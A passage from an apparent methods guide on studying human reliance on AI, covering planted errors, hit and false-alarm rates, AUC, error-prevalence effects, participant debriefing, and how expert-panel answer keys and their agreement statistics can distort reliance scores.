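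McAleese and colleagues went further to make errors hard to find. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors tested each bug on an AI critic and were supposed to use only bugs that the critic missed in at least one of three attempts. The team didn't enforce this requirement strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. Contractors also explained each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. Raters could later use these explanations to judge whether a critique had found the bug, and they agreed with each other more often than raters who had no explanation.

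These planted bugs were more severe on average than the natural ones in the same project, and harder for people to catch. The natural set contained only bugs that a person had already found, so the comparison doesn't show that natural bugs are generally easier to catch. McAleese and colleagues consider the difference between planted and natural bugs a key limitation of their method.

### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and AUC

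Two rates describe how well people tell altered outputs from sound ones:

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{\text{planted errors flagged}}{\text{planted errors shown}} \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{\text{sound outputs flagged}}{\text{sound outputs shown}}$$

A study has to report both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, because someone who flags everything has a hit rate of 100%. If flagging an output means rejecting it, then 1 minus the hit rate is over-reliance as traditionally measured, and the false-alarm rate is under-reliance. If participants also give their own answer before seeing the AI's, the team can calculate relative self-reliance (RSR) from the altered outputs and relative AI reliance (RAIR) from the sound ones.

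Both rates depend on how suspicious a person must be before flagging something. If people give a rating instead of a yes or no, the team can also calculate the AUC. This is the area under a curve that plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every rating threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen planted error is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound output, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

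Suppose a reviewer rates their agreement with five AI outputs from 1 to 5. Three contain planted errors and get ratings of 1, 3 and 4, while the two sound ones get 3 and 5. Of the six possible pairings of an error with a sound output, the error is rated lower in four, the same in one and higher in one. With the tie counted as half, the AUC is 4.5/6, or 0.75. If this reviewer flags only ratings of 1 or 2, the hit rate is one in three and there are no false alarms. Flagging ratings of 3 as well raises the hit rate to two in three and the false-alarm rate to one in two, but the AUC is still 0.75.

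### Twelve experts and 26 wrong scores

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors to test whether experts can tell when an AI judge of teaching videos is wrong. The judge, also called EduPanel, runs on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and scores videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, including factual accuracy, use of examples and pace. The 12 experts were graduates with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan. They rated 12 videos on four topics, including cell division and the centres of triangles.

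The experts first scored every video alone. In a second round, they saw the AI's score and its reasons for each quality, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could revise their own score. The instructions warned them that the AI could be wrong and told them to verify its scores rather than copy them. The instructions did not mention that the team had changed some scores.

The team altered 34 of the 120 AI scores by at least two points, with no more than three per video. It then excluded eight of these because the experts' opinions were unclear or because finding the error required knowledge that wasn't in the video. That left 26 planted errors, nine too generous and 17 too harsh. For comparison, the team used the 80 unaltered scores that were within one point of a reference score.

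| Experts' response | Planted errors | Sound AI scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with the AI (1 to 5) | 2.73 | 3.85 |
| Flagged the AI's score (agreement of 1 or 2) | 44% | 10% |
| Revised their own score | 21% of 312 ratings | 17% of 960 ratings |

The AUC was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.74 to 0.80. Dong and colleagues take this as evidence that experts use the AI critically. But the average expert flagged fewer than half of the planted errors, even though each was at least two points off on a five-point scale. Experts caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors.

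The AUC can be 0.77 when the hit rate is 44% because the AUC also reflects mild doubt, such as rating a planted error 3 and a sound score 4. Reducing the experts' ratings to flagged or not flagged lowers the AUC to 0.67. An organisation that acts only when an expert clearly disagrees would lose the benefit of the milder doubts.

The planted errors misled the experts in only about 3.5% of the 312 ratings that contained one. The experts revised their own score in about 66 of these ratings, and 17% of those revisions, or about 11, moved towards the planted score and away from the reference. Where the AI was right, the experts adopted its view in 16% of ratings. Dong and colleagues report the 17% and 16% side by side, which makes the harm and the benefit look equal, but the 17% is a share of revisions and the 16% is a share of all ratings where the AI was right.

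The 3.5% probably understates how far people would follow wrong advice in other settings. Everyone already had a score of their own, and keeping it took no effort. If a single expert had reviewed each video and the AI's score had stood unless that expert objected, a planted error might have gone uncorrected about 56% of the time.

Excluding the eight altered scores also makes the result look better. The team had good reason to exclude them, since an error that participants can't verify is a poor measure of how carefully they check. But the errors in real AI output aren't limited to ones that people can verify. In one video on meiosis, the narrator places DNA replication in the wrong phase of the cell cycle. EduPanel detected the error, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. These experts would probably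 miss a similar mistake by an AI, and the screening rule would have excluded it from the hit rate.

Another problem is that the reference scores were partly based on the AI's output. One researcher set them after reading the experts' first ratings, their discussion and the AI's comments. The AI's scores were off by 0.55 points on average against these reference scores, but by 0.85 points against a consensus of the experts' unaided ratings. After seeing unaltered AI scores, the experts improved by 0.14 points against the same reference scores, and by 0.05 to 0.10 points against four sets made without AI. No group rated the same video twice without AI, so some of that improvement may also come from rating the video a second time.

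The planted-error results hardly depend on which key is used. The AUC was 0.77 or 0.78 with all five keys, probably because the planted scores were so far off that small changes in the key rarely mattered. A key made without the AI isn't necessarily better. The AI's correct remark about meiosis would have counted as a mistake under the experts' unaided consensus.

Dong and colleagues left out six unaltered scores that were more than one point from the reference. These were apparently natural errors, so reporting how often the experts flagged them would have allowed a small comparison with the planted errors.

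### Errors of omission

Most of the errors described so far are wrong statements, but an output can also mislead by leaving something out. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted both wrong statements and omissions in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewers. The study had no human participants, but anyone who relies on AI reviews needs to know what those reviews miss.

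Litvak listed 62 types of error, from faulty statistics to unjustified claims about causes, and planted ten errors in each paper. The AI models found nearly all the errors in the first set, so Litvak made them harder to find by deleting text as well as changing it. In one paper, Litvak deleted the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

The best system, a version of GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial review tool, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak had removed a paper's statements about its pre-registration and about having reported every measure. Without them, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked.

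Litvak tested the models between March and June 2026, so the ranking is out of date. The failure on omissions is more useful to someone designing a study. A reviewer can see a wrong sentence and question it, but has to know what should have been in the paper to notice an omission. A study that plants only false statements would not measure this skill. Omissions are also harder to confirm as errors. A paper may not mention pre-registration because the study had none, so the team has to decide beforehand what a careful reviewer should ask for.

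The benchmark gives hit rates but no false-alarm rates. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and the 11 systems that Litvak ranked made 3,641, or about 364 per paper. Many were probably duplicates, and some may have identified real flaws in the original papers. Nobody knows how many were wrong, so a reader can't tell whether catching 93 errors instead of 71 is worth the work of going through the pooled comments. Running the same systems on the unaltered papers would have shown how many comments the systems make without planted errors, and experts could have checked a sample.

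An AI model also decided which comments matched a planted error, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions and some of the planted errors. The gap between 71 and 30 is too large for a few mistakes to explain, but they could account for gaps of a few errors between systems.

### Estimating how many natural errors remain

Planted errors can also help estimate how many natural errors reviewers have missed. Harlan Mills suggested this for software around 1970, borrowing a method biologists use to count fish. They release tagged fish, which correspond to the planted bugs, into a lake, catch a sample later and see what share of it has tags.

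If reviewers find natural errors as easily as planted ones, then

$$\text{estimated natural errors} = \frac{\text{natural errors found}}{\text{share of planted errors found}}$$

Suppose a team plants 20 errors in a long AI-written report, and reviewers find 15 of them along with 9 natural errors. The reviewers found 75% of the planted errors, so they probably found about 75% of the natural ones too. That implies about 12 natural errors in total (9/0.75), with about three still undiscovered.

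If natural errors are only half as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers would have found 37.5% of them. The estimated total is then 9/0.375, or 24, which leaves 15 unfound. The team would see the same 15 planted and 9 natural errors in both cases, so it can't tell from its own data which estimate is better.

Chance adds more uncertainty. Even if planted and natural errors are equally easy to find, the 95% confidence interval for the total number of natural errors runs from 9, the number already found, to 22. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, gives an example of a related method that uses a second programmer's finds in place of planted errors. If two programmers each find 25 bugs, and four of those bugs are found by both, the best estimate is 156 bugs in total, with a 90% interval from 88 to 328.

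The formula also assumes that all errors are equally hard to find. According to the report, if reviewers find only the easier errors, whether planted or natural, the estimate will cover only those. The report suggests sorting errors by difficulty and estimating each group separately. In its invented example, a program has 1,200 easy, 600 medium and 200 hard bugs. The estimates for the easy and medium groups are correct, but the second programmer finds no hard bugs, so that group cannot be estimated. Pooling all the bugs gives an estimated total of about 1,700 instead of 2,000.

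For AI output, the groups could be wrong numbers, unsupported citations and omissions. Litvak considers a similar correction for research papers. If reviewers catch only 10% of some type of error, one would multiply the number they found by ten to estimate the total. Like the estimate for hard bugs, this doesn't work for a type that nobody catches.

Someone also has to confirm that the natural errors are real. If three of the nine turn out to be false alarms, the estimate drops from 12 to 8. An expert can check nine claims in far less time than the whole report, so the method is useful when a full answer key is too expensive. The result is best given as a range, such as "12 if natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, 24 if they are half as easy", with a confidence interval for each estimate.

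### How often errors should appear

Planting many errors gives a more precise estimate of the hit rate but makes the AI look less reliable than it is. The table shows the effect for a reviewer with a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 10% who reviews 1,000 outputs.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Wrong outputs rejected | Sound outputs rejected | Share of rejections that are right | Correct decisions | Correct if the reviewer accepts everything |
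|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 375 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 88% | 825 | 500 |
| 10% | 75 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 45% | 885 | 900 |
| 2% | 15 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 13% | 897 | 980 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. When half the outputs are wrong, 88% of the rejections are right and the reviewer easily beats the deference baseline. When 2% are wrong, only 13% of the rejections are right, and accepting everything would be more accurate. The reviewer beats the baseline only if more than about 12% of the outputs are wrong. A study that plants errors in half of its outputs therefore can't show whether human review improves on a highly accurate AI unless the team recalculates the results for a realistic error rate. If missing an error does much more harm than rejecting sound work, the review may be worthwhile even when only 2% of the outputs are wrong.

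That recalculation assumes that people are as vigilant when errors are rare as when they are common, but much of the evidence suggests they aren't. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images had one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

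The same thing seems to happen to professionals at work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms with known results, half of which showed cancer, into the normal workload of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. They added them slowly enough that only about 1% of all the mammograms the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, up from about 0.3%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers.

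Nine months later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in one sitting, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. They also raised more false alarms (27% against 20%), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The settings also differed in that the second was plainly a test. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real, which makes it harder to explain the extra misses in the clinic by anything other than the lower frequency of cancer.

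If people demand stronger evidence before reporting something rare, they would be expected to miss more cases and raise fewer false alarms. Their ability to tell the two kinds of case apart need not change, and Evans and colleagues cite a laboratory study of radiologists in which frequency didn't affect the AUC. A hit rate from a study with many planted errors probably won't hold when errors are rare, but the AUC may, which is a good reason to report it along with the hit and false-alarm rates.

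Feedback can change vigilance too. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) ran a contest in which 290 people used a medical image labelling app to decide whether white blood cells were cancerous. Participants were shown the correct answer afterwards for a third of the images. Among the images without feedback, 20% showed cancerous cells for every participant. Among those with feedback, the rate was 20% for some participants and 50% for others.

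Participants whose feedback images were 20% cancerous missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the other set and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the healthy ones. Those whose feedback images were 50% cancerous missed fewer and raised more false alarms. The 50% feedback also raised the share of cancerous cells across the whole contest from 20% to 30%, so either change could have made people more alert. In a study of reliance, the practice round matters as much as the main task, because participants may start the real cases too suspicious if the AI is wrong in half of the practice ones.

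*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, and suggests that its task may have been too easy to show one. Rarity is therefore likely to matter more for subtle errors, which are also the ones most worth planting.

People who see more errors also become less willing to use the AI. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the failures were on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference.

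Bids fell less than the tool's record justified. If participants expected the same success rate in their own attempts, the chance to use the tool was worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. They had to write their own instructions for it, which may explain some of their caution. Still, those who had seen only one failure bid far below the value its record suggested, while those who had seen five bid close to it. A study that plants errors in half of the outputs might therefore find reliance that looks appropriate and miss under-reliance on a better AI.

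Testing participants at a realistic error rate takes a lot of reviewing. To show participants 20 planted errors at a rate of 2%, the team needs 1,000 outputs. Reviewing them would take more than 800 hours at about 50 minutes each, the typical time that McAleese and colleagues' contractors took to review a piece of code. The team can save time by measuring the AUC with frequent errors for most participants, then giving a smaller group a realistic rate to see how far the hit rate falls. The team should also count natural errors towards the rate, since participants respond to all the errors they notice.

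Planting errors at a realistic rate can still change behaviour, because reviewers who suspect a test may check more carefully. The American air-defence system SAGE put artificial aircraft on radar screens partly to keep its operators alert.

### Consent, debriefing and removing the errors

Participants have to consent to a study without learning enough to spoil it. A consent form can say that some outputs may contain errors, including ones the researchers introduced, without saying how many or where. This warning probably makes people more careful than they would be at work. Because every group gets the same warning, it distorts comparisons between groups less than it distorts the hit rate itself. Dong and colleagues warned their experts only that the AI could be wrong. A team that doesn't tell participants beforehand that it planted errors needs an ethics board's approval, and should tell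 them afterwards.

In the mammogram study, all 14 radiologists gave written consent and the hospital's review board approved the plan, but none of the radiologists knew which cases were planted. Evans and colleagues gave the planted cases invented patient names and kept their readings out of official records. If a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report on a planted case, the team revealed that the patient wasn't real. This prevented unnecessary follow-up while keeping the other planted cases hidden.

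Debriefing should cover every altered output, including the ones a participant judged correctly. Someone who accepted a false claim about a drug may otherwise remember it as true. Participants should also learn how often the AI is wrong without the planted errors, or they may leave with an unfairly low opinion of it. If pay depends on accuracy, nobody should earn less because they happened to get more altered outputs. Anthis and colleagues gave everyone the same starting money regardless of how many failures they saw, and debriefed them at the end.

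The last task is to remove the planted errors. Cameron (2013), in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, gives an example in which a team plants 100 faults in a program. Testers find 73 of them and 219 real faults, which suggests that the program had 300 real faults and that 81 remain. The 27 planted faults they missed are also still there, so by this estimate a quarter of the remaining faults are planted. SWEBOK's *Chapter 4*, part of a standard guide to software engineering, warns of the risk of leaving planted faults in the software.

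The simplest precaution is to plant errors only in copies that nobody will use. The team should also list every change, with the exact text before and after, and compare the files by computer when the study ends. In a live software project, where reviewers need to believe that the code is real, someone outside the review should block every altered change from being merged, even if the reviewer approves it. The team should transfer any useful improvements a reviewer makes to an altered copy into the unaltered version, then discard the altered copy.

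## Expert panels and imperfect answer keys

Planted errors let experimenters score people's decisions only on the claims they altered. To score decisions on the rest of an AI's output without waiting for an outcome, experimenters usually use the combined judgement of an expert panel as the answer key. Medical researchers have done this for decades because many diseases have no single test that is always right. But experts make mistakes, and when an AI is highly accurate, even a few mistakes in the key can make appropriate reliance look like over-reliance.

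### How a panel produces a key

Panel members should know the narrow field a question comes from and have no stake in the result. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit six sets of questions used to test AI, and let them choose or skip questions according to their speciality. Panels are often small. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, reviewed 81 medical studies. Of the 63 that gave the panel's size, 29 used two members and 18 used three. Three is a sensible minimum, because two members who disagree have no majority.

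Each expert should first judge alone and write the judgement down. In *A Novel Host-Proteome Signature for Distinguishing between Acute Bacterial and Viral Infections*, a study of a diagnostic test, three doctors labelled each patient without seeing one another's labels, which prevented group pressure. They also didn't see the test's result.

For the same reason, a panel in a reliance study shouldn't see the AI's answer or the participant's decision. Experts who see the AI's answer may adjust their own answers towards it, which would bias the answer key in favour of participants who followed the AI. The EduPanel study ran this risk, since the researcher who set its reference scores had read the AI's comments.

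A panel that judges the output itself, such as a literature review, has to see it, but the experts can first write down what a good answer would contain. For two of their six question sets, Ansari and colleagues similarly asked reviewers to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution. Another option is staged unblinding, in which the panel judges each case without the test result, then again with it. Two of the studies in Bertens and colleagues' review used this method. Researchers who use it in a reliance study should keep both sets of judgements and ask the experts to explain every change, because the AI may have misled them or pointed out a real mistake.

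The experts discuss the cases after judging them independently. Discussion can correct simple slips, such as an overlooked footnote, but it can also let the most confident person win. The team should save the first judgements and decide beforehand how to combine views that still differ, for example by majority vote, averaging or calling in another expert. The radiology panel in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) settled disagreements by discussion without a fixed rule, and some X-rays with identical first ratings ended up with different final grades.

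The panel also needs an "undecided" category, or it will have to present guesses as answers. *BV score differentiates viral from bacterial-viral co-infection in adenovirus PCR positive children*, a study of another infection test, labels a patient "indeterminate" when the experts reach no majority or when most of them choose that label. Of the 58 studies that Bertens and colleagues judged to have described their categories adequately, 33 classified the disease only as present or absent.

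Readers can't judge an answer key without knowing how the panel made it. *The LEADING guideline* (Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues, 2025) lists 20 things to report, including the experts' training, what they could see, how well they agreed and how they settled disagreements. Eijsbroek and colleagues checked 30 published studies, which left out a third of these items on average. Most didn't report how well the experts agreed.

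Even a well-run panel can judge only the material it is given. In a study by Si and colleagues, reviewers changed their scores for research ideas after someone had carried the ideas out. A more careful panel reading the same proposals might have made the same mistakes.

### A blinded panel in use

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, used a panel to judge 280 runs in which an AI system tried to carry out a social science study, from the research question to the draft paper. The AI worked alone in half of the main experiment's 200 runs. In the other half, fixed code handled the data and the statistics, and a person had to approve the question, the method and publication. The remaining 80 runs tested the fixed code and the human approvals separately.

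The same three reviewers, all PhD-level economists or quantitative social scientists, judged every run without being told which set-up had produced it. Each reviewer passed or failed the run on three points: whether the data could answer the question, whether the causal argument was credible, and whether the text matched the results. A majority vote decided each point. The panel found critical failures in 72% of the runs where the AI worked alone and 16% of the supervised ones.

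The blinding was probably incomplete, because some supervised runs ended with a documented refusal to publish, which the other set-up could not produce. Those refusals also affect the main result, because Zhu and colleagues counted a refusal over a design flaw as a success. Of the 100 supervised runs, 35 lacked a credible causal argument, but only 16 counted as failures. Supervision still helped, but part of the improvement came from withholding bad studies rather than producing good ones. Counting refusals this way is reasonable if the aim is to keep bad research out of journals, but a study of reliance would also have to count refusals of sound work.

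### Why agreement isn't accuracy

Researchers usually report how well a panel agrees with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the share of cases on which two experts agree, and *p_e* is the share on which they would agree by chance if each expert kept their own totals of passes and fails but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

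Suppose two experts agree on 90 of 100 outputs. If each expert passes 50 of the 100, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80. If each passes 90, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is only 0.44. A low kappa may therefore mean that failures are rare, so a study should also report raw agreement. For larger panels, researchers can average kappa over all pairs of experts or use a related statistic, Fleiss' kappa.

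In Zhu and colleagues' main experiment, the average kappa between pairs of reviewers was 0.67. If half of the outputs deserve to pass, that corresponds to agreement on about 84% of them. To get from agreement to accuracy, we have to assume something about the reviewers' mistakes. If all reviewers are right with the same probability *r*, whether an output is good or bad, and their mistakes are independent, then

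$$\kappa = (2r - 1)^2$$

A kappa of 0.67 then means that each reviewer is right 91% of the time and the majority 98% of the time. But if all three reviewers make the same mistake on 10% of the outputs, and only their other mistakes are independent, the same kappa means that each reviewer is right 81% of the time and the majority 87%. The reviewers' votes alone are not enough to determine which assumption is closer to the truth.

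Agreement among experts can fall as their accuracy rises. If all the experts on a panel have learned the same false fact, they agree perfectly (kappa is 1), and agreement falls when the first of them learns the truth.

### How errors in the key distort reliance scores

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions with 98% accuracy, and the panel's answer key is 95% accurate. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the key is equally likely to be wrong whether the AI is right or wrong.

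| | Key right | Key wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 931, marked right | 49, marked wrong |
| AI wrong | 19, marked wrong | 1, marked right |

The key marks 68 of the AI's answers as wrong, but the AI was in fact right on 49 of them, or 72%. Where both are wrong, they must have given the same answer, so the key marks the AI as right. For an AI with accuracy *a* and a key with accuracy *k*, the share of "AI wrong" cases in which the AI was actually right is

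$$\frac{a(1-k)}{a(1-k) + (1-a)k}$$

The table gives this share for several combinations.

| AI's accuracy | Key 90% accurate | Key 95% accurate | Key 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 31% | 17% | 4% |
| 95% | 68% | 50% | 16% |
| 98% | 84% | 72% | 33% |

When the AI and the answer key are equally accurate, half of the AI's apparent errors are errors in the key. If the AI is 98% accurate, the key must be right on about 99.8% of the questions to bring that share below 10%. A panel accurate enough to study reliance on an older AI may therefore be too inaccurate to study reliance on its successor.

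A perfect reviewer would accept all 980 right answers and reject all 20 wrong ones. According to the key, this person would have accepted 49 of the AI's 68 wrong answers, an over-reliance rate of 72%. A good but imperfect reviewer, who accepts 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, would seem to over-rely in 77% of cases. Someone who flips a coin to decide would score 50% and look the least over-reliant of the three. The coin-flipper's under-reliance rate would still reveal the poor judgment, because errors in the key hardly affect that measure, since only one of the 932 answers marked right is actually wrong.

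Errors in the answer key also distort RSR. Suppose the person's first answers are right 70% of the time, independently of the AI and the key. Then in just over half of the cases that seem to belong in RSR's denominator, the AI was right and the person was wrong. Switching to the AI's correct answer in those cases lowers the person's RSR.

These calculations assume independent errors. If the key and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, the distortion can instead be towards apparent under-reliance.

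### Answer keys that the AI corrected

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found errors in their answer key when they tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. Specialists supplied the problems and solutions, often by changing the parameters of a calculation in one of their recent papers. A typical problem would take a world expert a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, but several of those answers had first seemed wrong. The team consulted the specialists and found "subtle errors" in the human solutions. Each corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

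If there had been four such cases, the original key would have marked five of Astra's answers as wrong, and a physicist who accepted all five would have appeared to over-rely five times instead of once. The team also found two problems that did not specify a convention, so more than one answer was defensible. It adjusted the key to allow for the conventions it had seen the agents use.

Ansari and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale in their audit. Physics PhD students examined 250 answers by GPT-5.6 Sol that the original graders had marked wrong. They attributed 143 to a faulty question or reference solution, 95 to the grading, and only 12 to mistakes by the model. In one of the grading errors, an automatic grader had rejected *P*/(3√6) because the key had √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity.

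The students saw the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review, either of which could have swayed them. Two students labelled 196 of the answers, and their labels differed on 56. In 34 of those cases they disagreed only about whether to blame the question or the grader, and in the other 22 they disagreed about whether the model was at fault. Even if the model had been at fault in all 22, it would have made at most 34 errors out of the 250, or 14%. This calculation accounts only for cases where the students disagreed, so it can't rule out that the AI-written review misled both students in the same way.

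An audit of only the AI answers that the key marks wrong will miss some errors in the key. It can find cases where the AI is right and the key is wrong, but not cases where both have the same error. A team should therefore also recheck a random sample of the answers marked right, and mix the two groups without telling the experts how each answer was marked.

### Why adding experts may not help

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, as long as each member is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. If three experts with independent errors are each right 80% of the time, all three are right in 51.2% of cases and exactly two in 38.4%, so the majority is right in 89.6%.

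Now suppose each expert is still right 80% of the time, but they all make the same mistake on 10% of the questions.

| Number of experts | Majority right if errors are independent | Majority right if all share an error on 10% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 11 | 98.8% | just under 90% |

No panel can exceed 90% in the last column, however large it is, because every expert is wrong on the same tenth of the questions.

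Experts can share errors without speaking to each other. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an encyclopedia article on Condorcet's result and its successors, lists shared causes such as the same evidence, methods and concepts, and even heat or noise in the room. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that many expert panels work from a single body of evidence. If one expert believes a key paper that contains fabricated data, a second and third probably will too. A team gains more from an expert who uses a different method or dataset than from another who reads the same evidence.

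Some teams may be tempted to fill the panel with AI models, which are cheap and never tire. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models from three companies choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. With independent errors, their majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it managed only 93.3%. A common way to express this loss is the effective number of judges,

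$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With ρ at 0.56, the three models were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from smaller models, with a correlation of 0.21, were worth about 3.5. These figures describe how much the judges' average varies by chance, so they don't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. Combining six leading models with five weaker ones raised the effective number to 3.8, but this mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than that of the three strong models.

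*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar loss, finding that nine AI judges provided only as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. A team that treated unanimous verdicts as certain would have put all 51 mistakes into its answer key.

### Estimating experts' accuracy without a key

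Some statistical models estimate each expert's accuracy from the votes alone. They are a form of latent class analysis, which treats the true answer as a hidden variable that influences every vote. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known version for panels in 1979. Their method starts with a provisional key, such as the majority's answers, and uses it to estimate each expert's error rates. It then recalculates the probability of each answer, giving more weight to more accurate experts, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

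A simple case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose three experts answer yes-or-no questions, and each is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no. If their errors are independent and *A*₁₂ is the share of questions on which experts 1 and 2 agree, then

$$2A_{12} - 1 = (2r_1 - 1)(2r_2 - 1)$$

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are their accuracies. Three experts form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknowns. If experts 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the solution is that they are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The equations have a second solution in which all three are wrong that often, so we also have to assume that the experts do better than chance.

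The team can use these estimates to improve the answer key. When experts 2 and 3 outvote expert 1, the majority is right only 51% of the time, so the team should mark those questions as undecided.

Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed in 1980 that two raters are enough if they judge two groups of cases with different shares of true "yes" answers. The votes in each group provide three independent frequencies, and the six together are just enough to solve for six unknowns: the share of "yes" answers in each group, and each rater's error rates on "yes" and "no" cases. For the two groups, a team could use outputs from an older AI that makes many errors and a newer one that makes few. But the method assumes that raters are equally accurate in both groups, and the newer AI's errors may well be harder to spot.

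Both methods also assume that, for a given true answer, one expert's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Shared training or a shared AI tool breaks this assumption. Suppose experts 2 and 3 start consulting the same AI. Each expert's accuracy stays the same, but they now agree on 80% of questions instead of 62%.

| | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when experts 2 and 3 share an AI |
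|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| Expert 2 | 80% | 80% | 97% |
| Expert 3 | 70% | 70% | 82% |

The model now ranks the best expert last because it counts the extra agreement between the other two as accuracy. It will therefore give their shared errors more weight in the key.

As with a reference group of forecasters, panel members should work without AI if possible and report any tools they did use. The team can also include questions with trusted answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of these for estimating each judge's accuracy and finding shared mistakes. The questions could come from planted errors or forecasts that have already resolved. A small set gives only a rough estimate. If all the experts make the same mistake on 5 of 50 trusted questions, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of such mistakes runs from about 3% to 22%.

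### Reporting scores under several keys

When experts disagree or can't decide, the team can score the same decisions against each plausible key and report the range. Baltay and colleagues' study shows how much the choice of key can matter. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from an AI. When they had help, the students gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final one.

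The first key used labels from the public database that had also supplied the AI's training labels. The second came from a radiologist and two trainees, who graded the X-rays without seeing the labels, the AI's answers, the students' answers or one another's ratings. They placed 23 of the 50 X-rays in a doubtful grade between healthy and diseased. Their agreement on healthy versus diseased, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was only 0.38.

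Baltay and colleagues handled the doubtful X-rays in three ways. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the students were right more often with the AI's help.

| Key | X-rays scored | AI's accuracy | AI's wrong answers that students accepted | Odds ratio for the AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database labels | 50 | 70% | 52% | 1.23 (significant) |
| Panel, doubtful ones left out | 27 | 78% | 35% | 1.16 (not significant) |
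| Panel, doubtful ones count as healthy | 50 | 70% | 46% | 1.02 (not significant) |
| Panel, doubtful ones count as diseased | 50 | 60% | 52% | 1.11 (not significant) |

Over-reliance ranges from 35% to 52% depending on the answer key, and the benefit from the AI is clear only with the database labels. Students with the AI's help scored 65.3% against those labels, which is worse than the deference baseline of copying the AI every time, but they beat that baseline by three points when scored on the panel's 27 clear cases, with 80.8%. The second result is unimpressive because 21 of the 27 knees were diseased, so answering "diseased" every time would have matched the AI.

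Baltay and colleagues report over-reliance as a share of all decisions. This share fell from 15.6% under the database labels to 7.8% on the panel's clear cases. Leaving out the doubtful X-rays accounts for 4.2 percentage points of the fall. The other 3.6 points come from only five X-rays, which were labeled healthy in the database but which the panel judged diseased. The AI had classified three of them as diseased, so 101 acceptances changed from over-reliance to appropriate reliance. It had classified the other two as healthy, so 51 acceptances changed from appropriate reliance to over-reliance.

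The kind of mistake that students seemed to accept also depended on the answer key. If the doubtful knees count as healthy, students accepted 354 wrong answers, of which 247 were false alarms. If those knees count as diseased, students accepted 533 wrong answers, all of them missed cases of disease. A hospital deciding what to warn its staff about would draw opposite lessons depending on which key it used.

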